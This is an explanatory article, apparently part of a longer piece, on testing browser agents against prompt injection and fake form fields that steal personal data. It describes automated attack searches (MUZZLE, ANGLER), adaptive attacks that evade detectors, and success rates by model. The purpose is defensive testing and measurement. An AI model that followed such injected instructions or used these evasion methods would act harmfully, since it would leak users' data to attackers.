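Chrome protects passwords more strictly than other personal data. 9to5Google reports that the model has no direct access to saved passwords and that Chrome needs the user's permission before it signs in with one. This resembles the placeholder approach. In the help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google warns that Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share the user's personal information with them. Google also says that Gemini Spark, its personal agent, may share data with third parties when it uses the browser, including names, contact information, files and preferences.

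Judging by these descriptions, neither protection would stop the theft of the recipient's name. The shop is on the list of sites where the agent may act, and the user wants the agent to type the recipient's name into a field for it. The critic might stop the agent from filling in the card-number field on the course page, because entering a card number does not serve the goal of choosing a course. This would work only if the description the critic receives included what the agent was about to type.

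Chrome also stops before some actions. Google Cloud describes explicit human approval as a requirement for any high-stakes step, such as finalising a contract, submitting a financial transaction or sending a mass email. Approval at the point of purchase protects the user's money, but by then the agent has filled in the form and a false field has already sent its contents.

### When nobody answers

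The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that defences often ask for human approval when an agent attempts something that breaks a policy. If the user is driving or asleep, the outcome depends on how the software handles an unanswered request.

| System | When it asks | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder rule | Never | The field stays empty |
| FIDES | Never | It refuses the action, and the agent can try another way |
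| UCM+ | Never | The agent works with what it can see, or fails |
| SOPGuard | Before data from one site goes to another | The agent does not enter the data |
| SPIDES | Before an action that breaks a policy | The action does not run |
| Chrome auto browse | Before it uses a saved password or takes a high-stakes step | The step does not go ahead |

In each case, if the user doesn't respond to an approval request, the task is left unfinished but no personal data is exposed. The number of requests varies a good deal. In Zverev and colleagues' tests, SOPGuard averaged 0.22 approval requests per completed task, about an eighth as many as SPIDES, largely because it checks much less. Chrome's protection is less certain than the table suggests. 9to5Google quotes Google as saying that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, so it may not ask for approval if it fails to recognise a step as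 a purchase.

A careless answer to a permission prompt may be worse than no answer. People tend to approve these prompts even when the action is plainly dangerous, so the ideal user in the SPIDES tests is an optimistic assumption. A developer who expects users to be away can remove the prompt and have the software refuse the action, save the agent's progress, and list the fields it left empty so that the user can fill them in later.

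## Testing the defences with simulated attacks

A site operator cannot choose which agents visit or how carefully their software handles personal data, but can test a new version of the site before release by sending agents through it with a fictitious person's details and seeing where those details go.

### A test with invented data

1. Put the release candidate on a test server with the same outside scripts that visitors will receive, and switch the payment system to test mode.
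2. Invent a new person for each run, with a name, email address, card number and passport number that appear nowhere else.
3. Give an agent these details and an ordinary task, such as ordering a gift card.
4. Record every field the agent types into and every request the browser sends. Keep the page open for a few minutes after the agent finishes, in case a script waits before sending.
5. Search the records for the invented data. Stop the release if any of it went into a field or to a host that is missing from the approved lists.
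6. Restore the site to its starting state and repeat with another person.

Because each value is unique, a match cannot be a coincidence. In the gift-card example, the recipient's name should reach shop.example. If it also appears in a request to collector.example, something on the page has copied it. The passport number should not be sent anywhere. Giving the agent data the task does not need lets the test catch fields like the credit-card field on Wu and colleagues' course page.

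The test has to record the fields and the requests during the run, because the false field in Liao and colleagues' attack deletes itself after sending its contents. Recording the fields also covers scripts that encode the data before sending it, which a search of the requests for the plain text would miss.

It helps to run the same task with a simple script that fills in the genuine fields without AI. If the script's data leaks too, the page contains ordinary malware that also threatens human visitors. If only the agent's data leaks, the operator should look for an injected element.

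### Choosing the test agents

An agent that resists injections can pass through a contaminated page without leaking anything, so the operator may wrongly conclude that the page is clean. If the agent has a chance q of falling for the injection in one run, the chance that n independent runs reveal it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula as for an injection that appears in only some page loads. The value of q varies widely between models. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent software with eight models on imitation websites. The agent clicked the button or link in a malicious pop-up 83.3% of the time with GPT-4o and 2.3% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5.5. At those rates, the chance of revealing the pop-up would be about 97% after two runs with GPT-4o and about 21% after ten runs with Sonnet 5.5. Reaching 95% with Sonnet 5.5 would take 129 runs.

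The operator therefore needs an easily misled agent to find contaminated pages, and a current, robust one to estimate the danger to people with up-to-date software. The easily misled agent must still fill in forms competently, or it will miss false fields along with genuine ones. At least one test agent should also read the HTML, including its labels, because an agent that works only from screenshots cannot find an invisible field.

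An operator can measure q by planting a harmless false field in a copy of the page and counting how often the agent fills it in. If the agent never fills it in, its clean results on the real page are little evidence that the page is free of injected fields.

Weak agents also make mistakes without being attacked, such as typing a card number into the gift message. The test therefore stops the release only for fields and hosts missing from the approved lists. It can just log other errors.

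### Searching for attacks with MUZZLE

The test with invented data checks the pages as they are. To find out whether a defence works, a developer also needs contaminated pages, and writing them by hand is slow and tends to repeat old ideas. Syros, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, automated the search for places to put an instruction and ways to word it. Their system uses several language models and works in three phases:

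1. It runs the agent on an ordinary task in a closed network of imitation websites, and records which parts of each page the agent reads or uses.
2. It ranks the places where an outsider could post text, such as comments, and drafts an instruction for the most promising one.
3. It runs the task again with the instruction in place. If the attack fails, it works out whether the agent ignored the instruction or never received it, and changes the wording or the location accordingly.

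A language model reads the record of each run and labels the attack as complete, partial or failed. The tester can also check the website directly, for example to confirm that a repository was deleted, so that the verdict does not depend on the model alone. A person also confirmed every complete attack.

In 100 runs, MUZZLE found 44 new attacks on four applications: a code-hosting site, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool. Each successful run counts as one attack, so some may be variations on the same idea. The attacks covered ten attacker goals, such as deleting an account or stealing login details. In another 27 runs, the agent adopted the attacker's goal but did not complete it. The attack closest to theft through a form led the agent to a fake login page, where an agent using GPT-4o entered the user's name and password in four of five runs.

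The location of the instruction affected whether attacks succeeded. For one goal, Syros and colleagues switched off the third phase and compared ways of choosing where to put the instruction. Two of five attacks succeeded in the places MUZZLE chose. None succeeded in a random place or in one fixed place, often because the text did not fit or the system could not edit the element. A test that always injects text in the same place may therefore overstate the agent's safety.

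They also ran nine detectors on 817 page states containing injections from these searches and on 109 clean ones. One detector caught 90% of the injections but flagged 98% of the clean pages. The other eight each caught at most about a third of the injections, even though the searches were not designed to evade detectors.

One representative successful search took about 15 minutes, more than a third of which went to starting and resetting the websites. A developer could easily run such searches overnight. The published results come from older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B) in agents with no dedicated defences, so they are weak evidence about current products. MUZZLE's attacker can post content but cannot change a site's code, so a developer testing for environmental injection would have to let the attacker add form fields and vary their position, visibility and labels.

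### Searching for attacks with ANGLER

ANGLER, from October 2026, searches a wider range of attacks on nine imitation websites. It varies the attacker's goal, the wording, the placement and the timing, and can deliver an attack through ordinary page text, a pop-up, a notice, an advertisement or the user's own request. It first tries each type of attack on each kind of task. Then it revises earlier attempts, often starting from near misses, in which the attack took effect but did not last until the end of the run.

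The two systems also differ in how they verify success. ANGLER uses a program to check the website's stored state. An attack counts as successful only if the unauthorised change, such as a message or a new account setting, is absent at the start and present at the end. Other checks record whether the agent completed the user's task and whether an earlier malicious effect has disappeared. None of these checks relies on a language model's judgement or the agent's own account of what it did.

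Across the eight models, ANGLER's attacks succeeded an average of 20.36% of the time, compared with 15.24% for attacks chosen at random. Each method had 100 runs per model on each site. These averages include attacks in the user's own request, which a contaminated page cannot deliver. No type of attack through the page succeeded more than 2.3% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5.5 or 0.5% against GPT-6.1 Sol, while the same types succeeded 29% to 42% of the time against GPT-4o.

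Adapting the attacks helped only a little against some models. Random attacks succeeded against Qwen3-VL 11.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues ran ANGLER three times against that model and got 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%, so the gain may be due to chance. ANGLER also used a fairly small model, with 9 billion parameters, to revise its attacks, and a stronger one might have found more attacks that worked.

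Checking the website's state reveals a deleted account but not stolen data. If a false field copies a recipient's name to an outside server, the shop's records still look normal. A developer who uses ANGLER's approach to test for such theft should count an attack as successful when made-up test data reaches an unapproved field or host.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Many defences that do well against a fixed list of attacks fail once an attacker can revise those attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and against users' attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty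 of computing power, so their results show that these defences can be broken but don't measure how often a real attacker would make the effort.

Newer models resist older attacks much better but remain vulnerable to new ones. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that recent Gemini models follow fewer than 1% of the injections collected in a public contest. They then had teams of AI agents share notes and revise attacks together, and these attacks worked against models that had seemed robust. Every model they tested was less resistant to more capable attackers. They had switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, and the attacks arrived through software tools instead of web pages, so the results do not measure the safety of a finished browser agent.

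Detectors and specially trained models are both vulnerable to adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), these attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that had done best against fixed attacks.

Limits outside the model seem to resist attacks better. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DRIFT, a system-level defence, with three models. Fixed attacks succeeded between 0.3% and 3.9% of the time. Adaptive attacks more than doubled those rates, to between 1.5% and 9.0%, which is still fairly low.

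*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from models over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Protecting a form is harder. Nobody was supposed to receive those secrets, but a shop needs the recipient's name, so the code also has to determine which field and which host should receive it.

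### Adaptive attacks on web pages

*BrowseSafe++* reports the largest adaptive test on web pages. Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose 1,024 of their contaminated pages, each with a user's task and an attacker's goal, and put them in a closed environment with invented private data. They defined in advance what counted as a successful attack. The attacker started with the original injection and could revise its wording, formatting or position after each failure, for up to 64 attempts in total.

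| Model running the agent | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Within 64 attempts, goals that change application state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
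| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

A fixed test can underestimate the risk and rank agents in the wrong order. Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 against the original injections, but it was about three times as vulnerable once the attacker could adapt.

Some of the increase comes from having more attempts. If each attempt with an unchanged injection had an independent 0.59% chance of success, at least one of 64 attempts would succeed 32% of the time. That is far below the 95.41% for Kimi K2, so the revisions must have helped a great deal.

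The last column is the most relevant to false form fields because its goals required the agent to do something, such as alter a file or send a message. Many of the other goals only required it to give the user a different answer. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were much better at refusing to act for the attacker than at keeping the attacker's influence out of their answers. But few of the benchmark's injections resemble a false form field, so none of these rates is an estimate of how often an invisible name field would succeed.

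The researchers then put their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, in front of the agent that used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector read each page in Markdown and blocked any page it flagged.

| Successful attacks | No detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Within 64 attempts, goals that change application state | 82.13% | 66.67% |

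The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections but barely protected the agent from an attacker who kept trying. The attacker's average number of attempts rose from about 10 to 17, counting an attack that never succeeded as 64 attempts. This increase helps if each attempt uses up the attacker's resources or risks discovery, but it helps less if the attacker can buy the same agent, test attacks on a private copy of the page, and publish only one that works.

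In this test too, a completed task did not show that the attack had failed. The agent finished what the user had asked for in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed application state.

### Why WebSentinel's adaptive test settles little

*WebSentinel* includes a smaller adaptive test with a much better result. An automated attacker called AgentVigil revised the injected text on pages with malicious pop-ups, emails and messages. Its attacks succeeded 64% of the time without the detector and 6% with it. The detector's miss rate rose only from 0.7% to 2.0%. The developers explain that text has to become less harmful to pass the detector's checks, which also makes it less likely to mislead the agent.

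This explanation is plausible, but AgentVigil had at most 20 optimisation steps, which is very few for an attacker who can leave a program running overnight. In the *BrowseSafe++* test, attacks against the protected agent succeeded 60% of the time within 8 attempts, 70% within 16 and 84% within 64. Stopping at 16 attempts would therefore have understated the final success rate by 14 percentage points. The comparison is inexact, because an AgentVigil step may not be equivalent to a *BrowseSafe++* attempt.

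The test was narrow in other ways too. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the attacker's assistant, so a newer model might have revised the attacks better. The agent took only one action per page, and a language model judged whether that action served the attacker. The test did not use pages from Liao and colleagues' attack, so the 6% does not apply to false form fields. The developers list stronger adaptive attacks as future work. A more convincing test would start from injected fields, let the attacker change their labels, position and visibility, and continue until further attempts produced no new successes.

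### How many runs are enough

Suppose an operator runs the test with invented data 300 times and finds no leaks. If each run has the same chance p of a leak and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest leak rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs, p is about 0.0099, or roughly 1%. A quick approximation is 3 ÷ n.

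A rate of 1% is not reassuring for a busy site. Over 100 visits, the chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To bring that below 10%, the rate per visit would have to be about 0.1%, and showing this takes about 3,000 runs without a leak. In ANGLER's tests, an average run took between 64 and 300 seconds, depending on the model. Run one after another, 300 runs would take 5 to 25 hours, and 3,000 would take 2 to 10 days. Running many browsers at once would take less time but wouldn't reduce the cost.

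The formula also requires independent runs. Suppose a developer tests an agent ten times on each of 30 contaminated pages. If the agent always does the same thing on the same page, the 300 runs give only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. Testing new pages is therefore more useful than repeating runs, although a few repeats help show how consistent the agent is.

A low average can hide one very effective attack. If 299 of 300 false field designs never work and one always does, the average success rate is 0.33%, but an attacker who finds the one that works will use it every time. The 1% limit applies to the mixture of pages in the test and doesn't guarantee protection against someone who searches for the worst case, so a developer needs to test with adaptive attacks as well as many runs.

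When an operator is deciding whether to release, a single leak matters more than hundreds of clean runs. If an invented name reaches collector.example even once, the page is sending data where it should not, and the operator should stop the release.

### Why the miss rates of two layers do not multiply

Developers often combine defences and estimate the result by multiplying. If a detector misses 5% of attacks and the agent follows 10% of attacks when it has no detector, this gives 0.5%. The calculation is correct only if the attacks that pass the detector are no more likely than others to mislead the agent. The general formula is:

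P(both fail) = P(detector misses) × P(agent follows, given that the detector missed)

An instruction that sounds like ordinary help text may get past both the detector and the agent's own resistance. If the agent follows 60% of the attacks that the detector misses, the combined failure rate is 5% × 60% = 3%, six times the first estimate. In the worst case, the agent's resistance adds nothing, and the failure rate is the full 5% that the detector misses.

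*BrowseSafe++* reports that adaptive attacks succeeded on 93.55% of tasks without the detector and 84.18% with it. The detector missed 5.47% of the original pages, and multiplying that rate by 93.55% would give a success rate of only 5.1%. But the injections on those pages were not written to evade this detector, while the attacker in the test kept revising until a version passed the detector and misled the agent. Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 were on pages that the detector had let through.

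The product was too low even for the original injections. It predicted that 0.22% would succeed, but 1.37% did. Part of that gap may come from attacks that aim only to disrupt the user's task, because blocking the page can itself disrupt the task.

A false card-number field that is visible and contains no instruction gets past wording detectors, visibility filters and instruction training, so adding more layers of these kinds would not help. A rule in code that allows card numbers only in approved fields could still stop the attack.

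A developer should therefore measure the combined failure rate directly, by running the whole system against the same attacks and counting those that get past every layer. Repeating the test with one layer switched off at a time shows how much each contributes. The adaptive attacker should also tune its attacks against all the layers at once. An attack tuned against the detector alone may fail against the agent, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the combined layers stop an attacker who is trying to beat them all.
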